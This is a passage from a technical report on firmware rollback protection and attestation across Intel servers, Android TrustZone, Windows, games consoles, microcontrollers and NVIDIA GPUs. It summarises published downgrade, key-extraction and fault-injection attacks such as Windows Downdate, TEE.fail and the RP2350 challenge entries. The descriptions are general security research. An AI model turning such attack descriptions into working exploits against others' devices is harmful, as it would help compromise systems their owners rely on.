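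At the time, Intel's attestation scheme used group signatures, which show that a genuine Intel processor signed but can hide which one. That protected users' privacy but made it hard to identify a processor with a stolen key. The newer scheme gives each machine its own certificates, which Intel can revoke if it learns of a theft.

### How strict verifiers are now

Nobody appears to have published a survey of which reference data verifiers used in 2025 and 2026, so the available evidence is about what the tools do. Intel's own verification service, Intel Trust Authority, applies new reference data to its results as soon as Intel publishes it. Fortanix says its verifiers check evaluation numbers, though it said so in a post promoting that service.

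A verifier that sends Intel the default request gets the standard data. Getting the strict data requires an extra parameter, so an operator who doesn't know about the parameter gets the more lenient data by default. Intel says that developers generally require an up-to-date result before their programs proceed, but with the standard data, a server missing a year's fixes can still produce that result.

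A verifier can also base its decision on the list of security advisories that Intel attaches to a status. Until late 2025, Intel's verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module from that list. Intel first identified the fault with recovery 18, and it also affected recovery 20. The status and the date were still correct, so a verifier that checked only those was unaffected. But a customer whose policy rejected particular advisories might have accepted a machine it meant to refuse.

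### Keys taken from the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers, including members of the SGX.Fail team, published two attacks that defeat even the strictest verifier. WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail carried out a similar attack on newer DDR5 servers and extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a machine that supports TDX. Both attacks need physical access to the server, because the researchers placed a device between the processor and a memory module to record the encrypted data passing between them.

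The protection failed because, on these processors, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer who can't decrypt the memory can still see when a value repeats, and this leaked enough about Intel's signing code to reveal the key. The first SGX processors used a scheme whose output changed with every write, but it could protect only a small amount of memory, and Intel replaced it on its large servers. Intel responded to the new attacks by saying that its memory encryption isn't meant to stop an attacker with this kind of equipment on the memory bus.

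The servers were running current firmware, so the stolen keys belonged to the current version. An attacker with the Provisioning Certification Key can use it to certify an attestation from a computer with no protection. The verifier receives a genuine certificate with the newest version numbers and the status "up to date". Requiring early data or the highest evaluation number does not prevent this, because the forged attestation meets every minimum that the real server would meet.

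Another TCB recovery would help only a little. If Intel raised a version number for that processor model, each chip would derive a new key, and strict verifiers would stop accepting the stolen one. But the hardware would encrypt memory as before, so an attacker who still had the server could install the update and repeat the attack to extract the new key.

A recovery might be more useful for a machine that an attacker handled only in the past. *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post by Elod on Intel's forum, describes a company worried about second-hand processors. Someone could extract the key months or years before the processor reaches its buyer, and use the key later. Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, and whether physically inspecting the server and then locking it up would be enough. Locking it up doesn't invalidate a key that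 someone has already copied. If the version number rose after the theft, verifiers that required the new version would refuse the copied key, unless the thief had also taken the root secret. Nobody had answered Elod by November 2025.

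## Phones and PCs that load old signed components

Intel's reference data covers the parts that Intel tracks, such as microcode and the TDX module. Phones and PCs also load privileged code after startup, often from ordinary storage, and each piece has its own version. If the loader checks only the maker's signature, an attacker can load an old copy of one piece while the firmware beneath it stays current. An attestation report that covers only the firmware would still be accurate, but it would not reveal the old copy.

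### Old programs in a phone's secure area

Most Android phones use TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that separates a secure area from Android and its apps. In the secure area, a small separate operating system runs trusted programs that check fingerprints and PINs, decrypt films and protect payment keys. The secure area is supposed to keep these secrets safe even if an attacker controls Android.

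The trusted programs' files are in Android's storage, and the secure area loads each one when an app needs it. The secure area checks the maker's signature every time, but an older signed copy also passes.

*Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's Nexus 5 and Nexus 6, Samsung's Galaxy S7 and Huawei's Mate 9 all accepted old versions of trusted programs. On the Nexus 6, the researchers restored an old version of the program that handles protected video, and a public exploit for a flaw Google had already fixed worked again. On the Nexus 5, they could also downgrade the secure area's operating system and the bootloader.

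Qualcomm's format for signed programs had a version field that could have stopped phones with its chips from loading old releases. But most of the programs the researchers examined had 0 in that field, and a loader can't tell the newest release from the oldest if both are numbered 0.

The phone makers gave the researchers several reasons for not fixing the problem. They said that a fix would take too many resources, especially for old phones, that the attack works only if the attacker has already broken into Android through some other flaw, and that some owners want to go back to older software. The second reason is weak, because the secure area exists to protect against attackers who have already broken into Android. The last has some force, because an old release of Android may need the trusted programs that came with it.

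Samsung said it had supported a fix since the Galaxy S8. A later study found that the Galaxy S9, released a year after the S8 and running firmware from March 2022, still accepted five trusted programs with known flaws.

### Measuring the minimum version on 51 phones

In the later study, *Spill the TeA* (USENIX Security 2024), Busch, Mao and Payer collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models and extracted 35,541 copies of 293 distinct trusted programs.

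The study covered the five phone makers with the largest shares of the Android market, which together accounted for more than 65% of it. For each maker, it grouped the models of the previous four years by chip supplier and sampled at least two phones from each group, with at least five firmware images per phone covering at least two years. It also included models that security researchers had already audited, some as old as the Galaxy S6, because those had more known flaws to track.

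The researchers worked out the format of the signed header in each kind of trusted program and read the version number, where there was one. They then sorted each phone's copies of the programs by date to see when the maker had changed a program's code and when it had raised the version number. They also compiled 37 known flaws from conference talks, blogs and makers' bulletins, and matched each one to its program by hand. They counted a phone as exposed from the day a flaw became public until an update raised the program's version number. If no update did, the phone was still exposed on its newest firmware.

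The table adds up the study's figures by maker.

| Maker | Phones | Firmware images | Copies with a known flaw | Times a version number rose | Phones that accept a flawed copy on their newest firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 22 | 738 | 1,735 | 190 | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 472 | 584 | 0 | 4 |
| Oppo | 9 | 56 | 97 | 0 | 5 |
| Vivo | 7 | 42 | 166 | 0 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

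The researchers found no published flaws in Transsion's trusted programs, and the secure-area software on its phones has no version numbers to raise, so its zeros don't mean that the phones are safe. The same applies to the Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones with Qualcomm chips, for which the researchers also found no published flaws.

Even at Samsung, only 22 of the 190 increases stopped a phone from loading a program with a known flaw. The study counts 265 flawed programs that phones on their newest firmware would still load, although its figures for the separate platforms add up to 307.

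### Makers that could raise the minimum and didn't

Xiaomi's phones with MediaTek chips run a system called BeanPod in their secure area. Its program format has no version number, so Xiaomi couldn't have blocked old programs by version without changing the system.

Nine of the Oppo and Vivo phones in the sample run Kinibi, a secure-area system that supports version numbers. Oppo and Vivo never raised these numbers, although Samsung had raised some on its own Kinibi phones. All nine phones accept trusted programs with published flaws.

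In the open-source secure-area system that Busch and colleagues use as their example, the loader keeps each program's minimum version in replay-protected flash memory and raises that minimum whenever it loads a newer copy. A maker only has to put a higher number in the next release, so makers probably can't blame a shortage of fuses when their devices load old programs.

When Samsung did raise the anti-rollback version number for a flawed program on its older Kinibi phones, it did so on average no later than the public advisory. On later phones with Samsung's own TEEGRIS system and Exynos chips, the increase came an average of 245 days after the flaw became public. The Galaxy S21 and S22 then began to receive increases with about every other firmware update.

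The researchers also tested whether the version numbers predicted how real phones would behave by trying to load old programs on four phones with the newest firmware available. They first gave themselves the control over Android that an attacker would need.

| Phone | Old programs loaded | Programs the researchers could crash |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 | 7 of 8 | 6 |
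| Xiaomi Redmi 9A | 9 of 9 | 7 |
| Xiaomi Redmi Note 11 | 7 of 7 | Not tested, no published flaws |

The S10 rejected only the program whose version number Samsung had raised, as it should. A crash shows that the old flaw is reachable, but taking over a program requires more. The researchers took over programs on two phones, the S10 and the Redmi 9A. The program they took over on the Redmi came from another model and had never been part of the Redmi's firmware, but the phone accepted its signature.

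Makers also sometimes stop shipping a trusted program. Xiaomi's Note 11S shipped with a flawed video program in 2021, and Xiaomi removed it in 2022, but the phone will still load the 2021 copy. A minimum version that rises only when a newer copy loads can't block the old one, because there is no newer copy. The maker would have to release a final version with a higher number or block the program by name.

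### What a raised version number gives away

Anyone who downloads a firmware update can see the version numbers in it. If a maker raises a program's number only after a serious flaw, attackers can infer from the increase which program to examine. Samsung raised the number for its video-protection program on the Galaxy A10 in May 2020, a month before it published an advisory about a critical flaw. It never raised the number on the S10, A40 or S20, whose copies of the program shared the same code. An attacker who compared two A10 updates could have learned where to look and then attacked the other three models with an old copy of the program.

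One company's update could also reveal a flaw in another company's phones. Busch and colleagues found 14 MediaTek programs that Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi all use. If Oppo raised the rollback version number of one of these on its Kinibi phones, that would point to a flaw in the same program on Xiaomi's BeanPod phones, which can't block the old version. The researchers found no clear case of this in their data, so it remains a prediction.

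This is a good argument against raising numbers one phone at a time, but it doesn't justify leaving them unchanged, since attackers can also find flaws by comparing old and new code. A maker can hide the signal by raising every number on a schedule, as Samsung does on its newer phones. That would quickly use up a fuse counter, but a number stored in flash memory can be raised many more times.

### How the makers replied

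Samsung confirmed that it protects models released after the Galaxy S22. It said the change had required a huge update, including to internal infrastructure, and that it couldn't apply the change to the phones the researchers had reported. The study's data look slightly better for Samsung than this reply suggests, because the S21 was already receiving regular version number increases, though even the newest models had some programs without a version number. The problem received no official vulnerability identifier, so a company that tracks flaws by identifier would have missed it.

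Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not answered when the study was published. The abstract of *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk for the CCC's hacker congress 39C3 at the end of 2025, still lists missing rollback protection for trusted programs among the widespread issues on Android.

Google left the counters unused on its older phones with Qualcomm's system so that owners could install any earlier release. From the Pixel 6 onwards, it ships the trusted programs inside the signed firmware image, and the secure area doesn't load others later, so the image's minimum version covers them all. The drawback, according to the researchers, is that other companies can't add their own trusted programs.

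### What Android's patch level covers

Android also ties cryptographic keys to software versions. An app can have the secure area create a key that never leaves it, and the secure area records the phone's Android version and security patch level with the key. The patch level is a date referring to Google's monthly list of security fixes. Newer phones record separate dates for the Android system, the phone maker's components and the boot image.

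Suppose an app creates a key in June and the phone later moves to the September patch level. The secure area updates the key to the September level before the app can use it again. If a thief then reinstalls the June software to exploit a known flaw, the secure area refuses to use the key because its patch level is newer than the phone's.

The phone can also attest the key with a signed certificate that lists the patch levels, whether the bootloader is locked, and whether the start-up check passed. A bank's server can use this certificate to require a minimum patch level before accepting a payment key.

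All of this describes the software images installed on the phone. Loading one old trusted program changes none of those dates, so the secure area still accepts the key and the certificate still gives the September level. The certificate doesn't list the versions of individual trusted programs, so a bank can verify every field and still miss that the phone is running a two-year-old fingerprint program.

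The bootloader field might reveal that an owner unlocked the phone to gain control of Android, but it would not reveal that an attacker broke into Android through a flaw in the running system, because that attack leaves the bootloader locked.

Key binding also depends on the trusted program that handles the keys. On the Galaxy S9, Busch and colleagues loaded an old copy of that program that had a known flaw, though they didn't crash it. An attacker who took over such a copy might skip the date comparison or sign certificates with any date. AMD's version-bound keys don't have this weakness.

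Busch and colleagues suggest that makers state in each security advisory whether they have also blocked the old signed component. They released their dataset so that others can check.

### A fully updated PC with old Windows components

At the Black Hat conference in August 2024, Alon Leviev of the security company SafeBreach demonstrated Windows Downdate, a tool that replaced current parts of Windows with older ones. According to SC Media's *Windows Downdate attack totally undermines Windows security; fix not yet ready*, Windows Update showed the machine as fully up to date throughout.

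The most serious downgrades concerned virtualization-based security (VBS). VBS uses a hypervisor to isolate a second, protected kernel from the ordinary one, so that malware with full control of ordinary Windows can't read password data. Leviev downgraded the protected kernel and restored a two-year-old hypervisor. He found no protection against downgrades in any of these layers, and he extracted usernames and hashed passwords.

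The self-report was wrong because it came from the process that Leviev had taken over. Windows checked the update files properly, then wrote a list of the replacements to make, which it trusted because the list was written after the checks. An administrator could substitute a different list, and Windows would then install old files as though they were an ordinary update. Windows Update afterwards appears to have checked the machine's record of completed updates rather than the versions of the files in use. Leviev could also modify the Windows tool that looks for damaged system files so that it would find nothing.

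A separate failure let Leviev switch VBS off. Microsoft offers a lock, stored in the PC's startup firmware, meant to keep VBS on. When he damaged the VBS files, Windows started without VBS despite the lock. SecurityWeek's *More Details Shared on Windows Downgrade Attacks After Microsoft Rolls Out Mitigations* reports that an additional "Mandatory" setting would have stopped the machine from starting. Windows didn't turn it on along with the lock, and Microsoft documented it only in September 2024. Most machines ran without it, as with the unused version numbers on phones.

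Leviev found a second flaw, in the copy of the old system that Windows keeps after a major upgrade. He said an ordinary user could exploit it. Microsoft agreed that an attacker would need only an ordinary user's privileges, but added that an administrator would have to be persuaded to restore the old system. Microsoft fixed the flaw in October 2024.

### Why Microsoft made the block optional

Leviev had told Microsoft about the flaws in February 2024, but no fix was ready when he spoke in August. A Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek, for its article *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks*, that the company had to revoke many old files and test this rigorously to avoid breaking things. Microsoft had to list which signed files Windows should refuse, whereas phone makers could have raised one version number per program.

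On 13 August 2024, Microsoft offered a list of old Windows components to block, as a signed policy that administrators could turn on themselves. *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) explains why Microsoft did not turn it on for everyone. The policy puts a lock in the PC's startup firmware. If someone later uninstalls a Windows update or restores an earlier backup, the PC may fail to start and show no error message. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove the lock. Recovery drives and network servers that install Windows also need the latest updates, or the PC won't start from them.

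An optional block was probably the right decision for most customers in August 2024. With a mandatory block, a company with thousands of laptops and some old recovery drives could have lost access to many of the laptops at once, while the attack requires an intruder who is already an administrator.

Blocking old components can also break other companies' software. Microsoft warned in *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026) that some backup programs might fail to open disk images because Windows now blocked a driver they relied on.

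Microsoft's view of administrators also affects how urgently it acts. According to SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*, the company typically doesn't consider an administrator gaining control of the Windows kernel to be crossing a security boundary. SafeBreach replied that this leaves room for malware that disables the system's defences. Microsoft's position is harder to defend for VBS, which is meant to protect secrets from someone who controls the kernel.

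### The block as it stands in 2026

In April 2025, Microsoft added a second policy that is on by default, and in July it extended the policy to all supported versions of Windows. MITRE's *Windows Secure Kernel Mode Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024), the public record of the flaw, gives 8 July 2025 as the date Microsoft completed its mitigations. As of July 2026, the policy with the firmware lock was still optional.

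The default policy loads each time the PC starts and blocks old VBS files until the PC shuts down. It has no firmware lock, so the PC still starts after its owner uninstalls an update. However, an attacker could bypass the policy by rolling it back together with the files and restarting the PC. Microsoft recommends the optional policy to administrators who want protection that persists across restarts.

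Windows 11 version 24H2, Windows Server 2022 and Windows Server 23H2 partly close the gap by tying the key that protects VBS data to the policy version. If an attacker rolls back both the policy and the files, Windows can no longer decrypt that data. Microsoft lets owners go back one update package without losing the key, so that they can undo a bad update. An attacker could presumably do the same.

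Attestation can detect a downgraded policy even when the PC's own update page shows nothing wrong. While Windows starts, it records the version of the policy it loads in a log that the PC's TPM protects. Microsoft's attestation services read this log and will not certify the machine as healthy if the policy is older than a required version. Companies can use these services, but most home users have no outside verifier and still rely on the update page.

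## Consoles and microcontrollers whose owners attack the fuse check

Unlike home PC owners, who are usually the victims of a downgrade, games console owners often want one, because an old release with a known flaw lets them run software the maker hasn't approved. They can work on the device at a bench for as long as they like and buy another if they break it, much as a state could with AI chips it held.

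To block an old release, a device has to burn a fuse when the minimum version rises, read its fuses correctly at every start, compare the number of burned fuses with the image's version, and then run the same image it compared. Owners and researchers have defeated all four steps, each on a different device.

### Xbox 360: fuses that never burned

On 31 October 2006, Microsoft released Xbox 360 system software with a flaw in its hypervisor, the part that allows only signed programs to run. *Xbox360 Hypervisor Vulnerability* (forahobby, 2007) republished the advisory of the anonymous hacker who found it. The hacker had unsigned code running within 16 days of the release and sent Microsoft the full details on 3 January 2007. Microsoft released a fix six days later, and the hacker published the details on 28 February. Only two releases, from a ten-week period, had the flaw, so owners who had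 installed the fix had to downgrade to one of them to use it.

Microsoft had planned for this with a "lockdown counter" in the processor's fuses, which has room for roughly 80 updates according to Free60, a wiki by hobbyists who write their own software for the console. Microsoft had originally meant to burn fuses only when an update fixed a critical flaw, but every update after the flawed releases raised the counter.

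The processor burned its own fuses, but the voltage for this came through a component elsewhere on the motherboard, according to Free60's page on that part. An owner who disconnected the component could install the update and keep the old count, so the console would still accept the flawed release. The design relied on each burn succeeding. A console could read the fuses back and refuse to run the new release until the count had risen, but this would also lock out customers whose boards had an ordinary fault in that circuit. Supplying the voltage from inside the chip would prevent owners from disconnecting it with a soldering iron.

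The job was cheap, but each owner had to open their own console and do it before installing the update. It didn't help owners whose fuses had already burned, and the counter made it very hard for them to go back to the old releases.

In mid-2007, hackers found a way around the fuses for updated consoles too. Microsoft had left in a manufacturing setting that made the software ignore the counter, even though the fuses held the right number. The setting was protected, but hackers got past the protection with a timing attack, which works out a secret value from how long a device takes to reject wrong guesses.

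Microsoft later also blocked a vulnerable boot loader. According to Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, attackers responded by disturbing the processor during the fuse check, so the blocked loader ran anyway.

### Nintendo Switch: a comparison that never ran

The Nintendo Switch, released in 2017, uses NVIDIA's Tegra X1 processor. JonLuca, a developer, describes the console's fuse check in *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*. Each release of the system software expects a certain number of burned fuses. If its boot loader finds fewer, it burns the missing ones and continues booting. If it finds more, the console doesn't start.

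JonLuca also published the expected counts. Releases 9.0.0 and 9.0.1 both expect 11 burned fuses, so an owner can switch between them. Release 8.1.0 expects 10 and won't start on a console that has run either. Release 9.1.0 burns the twelfth fuse. FuseCheck, a program that counts the burned fuses on an owner's console, lists 22 fuses for release 21.0.0.

On the Switch, the old release's boot loader checks the fuses. This works as long as nobody can alter that loader, which Nintendo's signature is supposed to prevent. But in 2018 researchers published a flaw in the Tegra X1's boot ROM that let anyone with physical access to the console run their own code before any of Nintendo's. That code could start whichever Nintendo release the owner chose and skip the fuse check.

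The rest of the console's defences didn't help, because they all start later. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) lists an isolated kernel, services with minimal privileges, randomised memory layouts and a security co-processor, and calls the console Nintendo's attempt at state-of-the-art platform security. A Switch with 11 burned fuses still had 11 while it ran release 8.1.0, so reading the count would have shown the correct minimum version but not whether the console was enforcing it.

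The attack on Nintendo's console needed no laboratory equipment and didn't require opening the case, and every processor with the same boot ROM had the same flaw. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (2022) shows that the flaw could also be exploited, after some adjustment, on a television box that NVIDIA sold with the Tegra X1.

NVIDIA's design left one way to correct a boot ROM. According to Switchbrew's *Fuses*, the chip has a set of fuses for patch data, which the boot ROM reads early on and uses to override some of its own contents. A manufacturer can therefore fix a mistake in chips that haven't left the factory. Later Switches no longer had the flaw. Some were apparently fixed with such patches, and the revised "Mariko" model has the fix in hardware, but consoles already sold remained vulnerable.

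JonLuca adds that a repaired console may still ship with old system software that has other flaws, and that many Switches on release 8.0.1 or earlier would be hackable to some degree. An owner who wants to use those flaws only has to refuse updates.

### ESP32: one image checked, another one run

The ESP32, a microcontroller that Espressif sells for connected devices, can store a minimum version for its main program in a field of up to 32 fuses. The boot loader enforces this minimum and raises it after a successful update.

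CVE-2024-28183 was a flaw in the order of the loader's checks. The loader read the application's version number from flash and approved it, then read the image from flash again to check its signature and run it, without rechecking the version. Because an owner can access the flash chip, they can supply an acceptable version number on the first read and an old release on the second. The old release still passes the signature check.

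This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Leviev's attack on Windows Update relied on a similar gap between checking the files and acting on the list. Flash encryption doesn't close the gap on the ESP32, because the owner only needs to replace one complete image with an earlier one.

In the published demonstration, the boot log shows a minimum version of 10 in the fuses and then an application with version 0 starting normally. The demonstration ran on an emulated chip with simulated flash, so it proves that the loader's logic was wrong but doesn't show how difficult the attack is on a real circuit board. There, the attacker needs hardware that acts as the flash chip and changes the data it returns at the right moment. That hardware would presumably have to stay attached, since the loader repeats the comparison at every start. This is a nuisance for a tinkerer but matters less to an owner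 with a rack of devices and a reason to keep them on old firmware.

Espressif corrected the loader in 2024. Because the loader is not part of the boot ROM, the company could fix it for new products without making new chips. Devices already in use are harder to fix. The ESP32 has a mode in which a maker can write the loader to flash only once, so devices set up that way can't receive the corrected version. Where a maker can replace the loader, an owner could presumably put the old one back, because the fuse field counts application versions, not loader versions.

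Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025), a white paper about a competing microcontroller, concludes that a device can't trust any code in its flash memory if an attacker has physical access, because the attacker could swap the flash chip. The paper's remedy is to copy the program into the processor's internal memory, check that copy, including its version number, and run it from there. This works only if the program fits in internal memory, which is usually much smaller than flash.

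### RP2350: fuses misread at start-up

When Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350 in August 2024, it offered 10,000 dollars to the first person to recover a 128-bit secret from the chip's fuse memory. The company had switched on secure boot and locked the secret against reading. After a month nobody had succeeded, and the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline. By the end of the year it had four valid entries. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

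The RP2350 also has a minimum version. The documentation of RS-Key, a firmware project for the chip, describes a thermometer counter with 48 fuses. The boot ROM enforces the minimum and raises it automatically, but the chip still accepts images with no rollback version until the maker burns another fuse that makes version numbers compulsory.

Nobody in the challenge attacked this counter, but it relies on the same fuse memory and boot code as the secret. Several of the attacks also let the attacker run unsigned code, which leaves them little need for an old signed release.

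Aedan Cullen's attack on the RP2350 came closest to attacking a fuse counter. When the chip starts, a circuit reads its configuration from the fuses, including whether a debugger may connect. The designers expected someone to disturb the power during these reads, so the circuit also reads a guard word, a known value stored in the same memory. A wrong guard word indicates that the reads next to it can't be trusted.

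Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explains that the fuse memory can keep returning the last value it sensed even while it has no power. The engineers had mistakenly assumed that a power fault would spoil the guard word too. If the last value sensed is a correctly read guard word, the chip uses it as its configuration. Read that way, the guard word happens to allow debugging and start the chip's RISC-V cores, a second pair of processor cores that secure boot doesn't cover. If the designers had picked a guard word that meant "everything locked" when misread, the same fault would probably have given Cullen a useless chip.

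Hextree's team instead disturbed fuse reads with electromagnetic pulses from a small coil on top of the chip, and found that pulses very early in the boot process could corrupt the values the chip read. In principle, the same fault could affect a rollback counter. If ten fuses are burned and the chip briefly reads seven, version 7 starts. The three copies of each step that CHIPS Alliance recommends may not help if one disturbance affects all of them during the read. Reading the counter several times at unpredictable moments, and stopping if the results differ, would make the fault harder to achieve.

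As a defence against faults, the RP2350 has four on-chip detectors that reset it when they sense a voltage disturbance. Hextree found that even at their highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough disturbances to make attacks feasible. They work less well at low clock speeds, according to the white paper, and the boot ROM runs at reduced speed. Electromagnetic pulses may also go undetected because they affect such a small area.

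The table lists the five attacks. The costs come from *Security Highlight* (2025) by Keysight, which tests chips for their makers. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) describe the attacks together in *Security through Transparency*, and their *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* gives the equipment each one requires.

| What failed | Equipment and access | Cost | Fixed in the revised chip |
|---|---|---|---|
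| The chip misread its configuration fuses | Voltage faults on a physically altered chip | Well under $1,000 | Yes |
| The chip skipped an instruction and restarted into unsigned code | Voltage faults on an unaltered chip | Relatively inexpensive | Yes |
| The chip checked the signature of one image and ran another | Laser on a chip with its package ground open | Under €1,000 with a home-built laser | Yes |
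| The chip failed to lock its fuse memory before allowing access over USB | Electromagnetic pulses on an unaltered chip | Not given | Yes |
| A microscope technique showed which fuses were burned | Focused ion beam on an opened chip | $400 to $600 an hour for several days | No |

Kévin Courdesses's laser attack shows a limit of the white paper's advice about internal memory. The chip had already copied the image into its own memory, but a single fault made it hash a different piece of data, which the attacker also supplied and which had a valid signature. The fault created a check-then-use gap that wasn't in the device's code.

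The ion-beam attack, by the security firm IOActive, has the widest consequences for attestation because it affects stored secrets in general. So far it reveals only whether at least one of two neighbouring fuses is burned. The RP2350 uses antifuses, which conduct only after programming. IOActive believes the method would work on all antifuse memories but hasn't tried it on other manufacturers'. Designers who keep a chip's root secret in such memory can't assume that the secret is unreadable. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each bit next to its opposite, so that every pair looks the same under the beam, and giving every device its own keys.

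### The repaired chip

Raspberry Pi changed the RP2350's wiring layers, which also hold the boot ROM, and released the result as revision A4 in July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says A4 fixes four of the five attacks and adds other defences to the boot ROM. The company stopped making the first version and withdrew unsold stock from distributors. By then it had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the chip, and many more chips had gone into other companies' products. The new revision can't fix devices already in use. Buyers can tell the revisions apart by a mark on the package.

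Two weeks later the A4 received a Level 2 certificate, listed in PSA Certified's *RP2350 (ROM A4) with TF-M 2.1.1 LTS* (2025). Level 2 mainly covers software attacks, so the certificate is little evidence that the chip can resist an owner who attacks it with a laser.

Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, then attacked the A4 with a laser. The chip stores the permanent setting that disables debugging eight times in its fuses and treats it as set if at least three copies are set. But an ordinary register, a small piece of working memory, can override that setting while the chip runs, and the register has no such redundancy. Plin used the laser to change the register's bits and regained control of a processor core on a locked chip.

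This alone didn't reveal the secret, because the firmware had already locked the page that held it. Plin therefore used a rescue function that restarts the chip and stops it before any firmware runs. At that point the firmware hadn't applied its stricter lock, and the chip's permanent lock settings still allowed trusted software to read the secret. Plin recovered all 128 bits and concludes that firmware can't fully prevent the attack, because it isn't running when the attack happens.

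Every fuse was intact and the chip read them all correctly, but the redundancy did not cover the working copy of the stored value. Plin argues that designers should extend it to the register that grants access. A version counter would have the same weakness if a chip copied the count into an unprotected register before comparing it.

The evidence comes from one chip. Preparing it meant opening the package from the back, which can destroy a chip. The equipment cost about $250,000. Plin told Raspberry Pi about the findings on 28 July 2026. In 2025 Raspberry Pi had no plans for a further revision but said it would react to new vulnerabilities.

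### What the second attack costs

Finding an attack takes far more work than repeating it. Marius Muench, who made the RP2350 skip an instruction, said his entry took several months and involved many dead ends. Keysight points out that an attacker could build the two voltage attacks into a modchip, a small circuit that an owner solders to the board to deliver the fault automatically. Modchips typically cost less than 100 dollars, and buyers don't need to understand how they work.

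Researchers found that briefly disturbing the Xbox 360's processor at the right moment could make it accept unsigned software, and others sold modchips that did this. For almost six years, the usual method was so unreliable that a console could take several minutes to start. Cheap Chinese copies drove a more expensive rival out of the market. Positive Labs' account describes a later method, found by its writer, that needs no modchip. The console already contained a small controller for its power buttons and fans, and the controller's firmware had no signature check, so owners could reprogram it to disturb the main processor.

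Microsoft updated the boot loaders, but it couldn't add protection against faults to processors it had already sold. The attack eventually required only the hardware that came with the console.

Prices for laser equipment are falling as well. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* puts commercial systems at up to 150,000 dollars and describes plans for a home-built one at about 500. Raspberry Pi admitted after the challenge that it had overestimated the cost and complexity of laser attacks and the effectiveness of its fault detectors. Plin's much more expensive setup included a camera that could locate the register by the faint light transistors give off as they switch. An attacker who already knew where to aim might not need the camera but would still have to open each chip and line up the laser.

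An RP2350 costs 1.10 dollars, so an attacker can ruin dozens of identical chips for practice before attacking the one that holds the secret. Practicing on an expensive processor costs more, but only while the attacker is still searching for an attack that works.

Some attacks stay slow no matter how often someone repeats them. Using an ion beam for three eight-hour days at 400 to 600 dollars an hour costs roughly 10,000 to 14,000 dollars per chip, with a moderate chance of destroying the chip before extracting the secret. Few people would pay that to downgrade a single device, but it's cheap if the chip contains a key that thousands of other devices share, or one that a remote verifier accepts from any machine, as with the keys extracted from AMD's processors.

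## Rollback protection in NVIDIA GPUs and the Caliptra design

NVIDIA confirms that its data-centre GPUs, which train and run most large AI models, have rollback protection, but it doesn't appear to have published how many fuses they use or what raises the minimum version. Raspberry Pi has published more about the fuses in a one-dollar microcontroller. CHIPS Alliance has published its rules for Caliptra in enough detail to work out what a verifier would learn from a chip that used it.

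### The layers NVIDIA describes

NVIDIA's product brief for the plug-in card version of the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, lists firmware rollback protection, key revocation and a security chip separate from the GPU (NVIDIA, 2022). Once a signing key is revoked, the card rejects every release that NVIDIA signed with it. AMD's proposed key switch for Naples would have worked the same way.

According to NVIDIA's developer blog, the Volta V100 authenticated its firmware cryptographically. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection. Hopper added a root of trust on the GPU die and measured boot, in which the chip records a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads.

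Old firmware might get into an H100 in at least two places. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, under the question *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing*, describes a chain that starts at the external security chip, "if present", and continues through three small processors on the GPU die. NVIDIA lists secure boot through the external chip as a supported feature of the plug-in card. Owners also update the external chip's own firmware. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes a server with H100 modules where one such update failed until the owner temporarily turned off the server's Secure Boot setting. If the external chip enforces the GPU's minimum version, an old release of the external chip's firmware could matter as much as an old release of the GPU's.

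*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes what NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, in which the GPU protects a customer's data from the server's owner, should withstand. The white paper covers Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. It lists software rollback and basic physical attacks as in scope, and sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. It doesn't explain how the GPU blocks a rollback. The closest it comes is a description of secure boot, which ensures that the GPU runs only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware, but an old signed release also meets both conditions.

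### Firmware 1.8.0 and the way back

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that on Hopper HGX systems, which are boards that carry several GPUs, rollback from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". The table lists this with NVIDIA's other statements about nearby releases.

| Firmware package | What NVIDIA has published about it |
|---|---|
| 1.6.0 | A known fault in the multi-GPU confidential mode could make a GPU drop off its connection during startup |
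| 1.7.0 | The recommended fix for that fault, and the minimum for the mode at its general release |
| 1.7.1 or earlier | No supported return from 1.8.0 or later |
| 1.8.1 | Part of DGX H100/H200 system release 25.12.2 |

"Not supported" could mean that 1.8.0 burns fuses and the hardware then refuses 1.7.1, or that the downgrade is possible but NVIDIA won't help an owner whose server fails afterwards. NVIDIA doesn't give a reason for the restriction, such as a security fix that it wanted to keep owners from removing. Under both readings, the advice for an ordinary customer is not to downgrade, but an owner who wanted the old firmware would try it and find out whether the hardware allows it.

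Even on the stronger reading, the restriction applies only to servers that have already installed 1.8.0. An owner can keep a server on 1.7.1 until a verifier requires a newer version.

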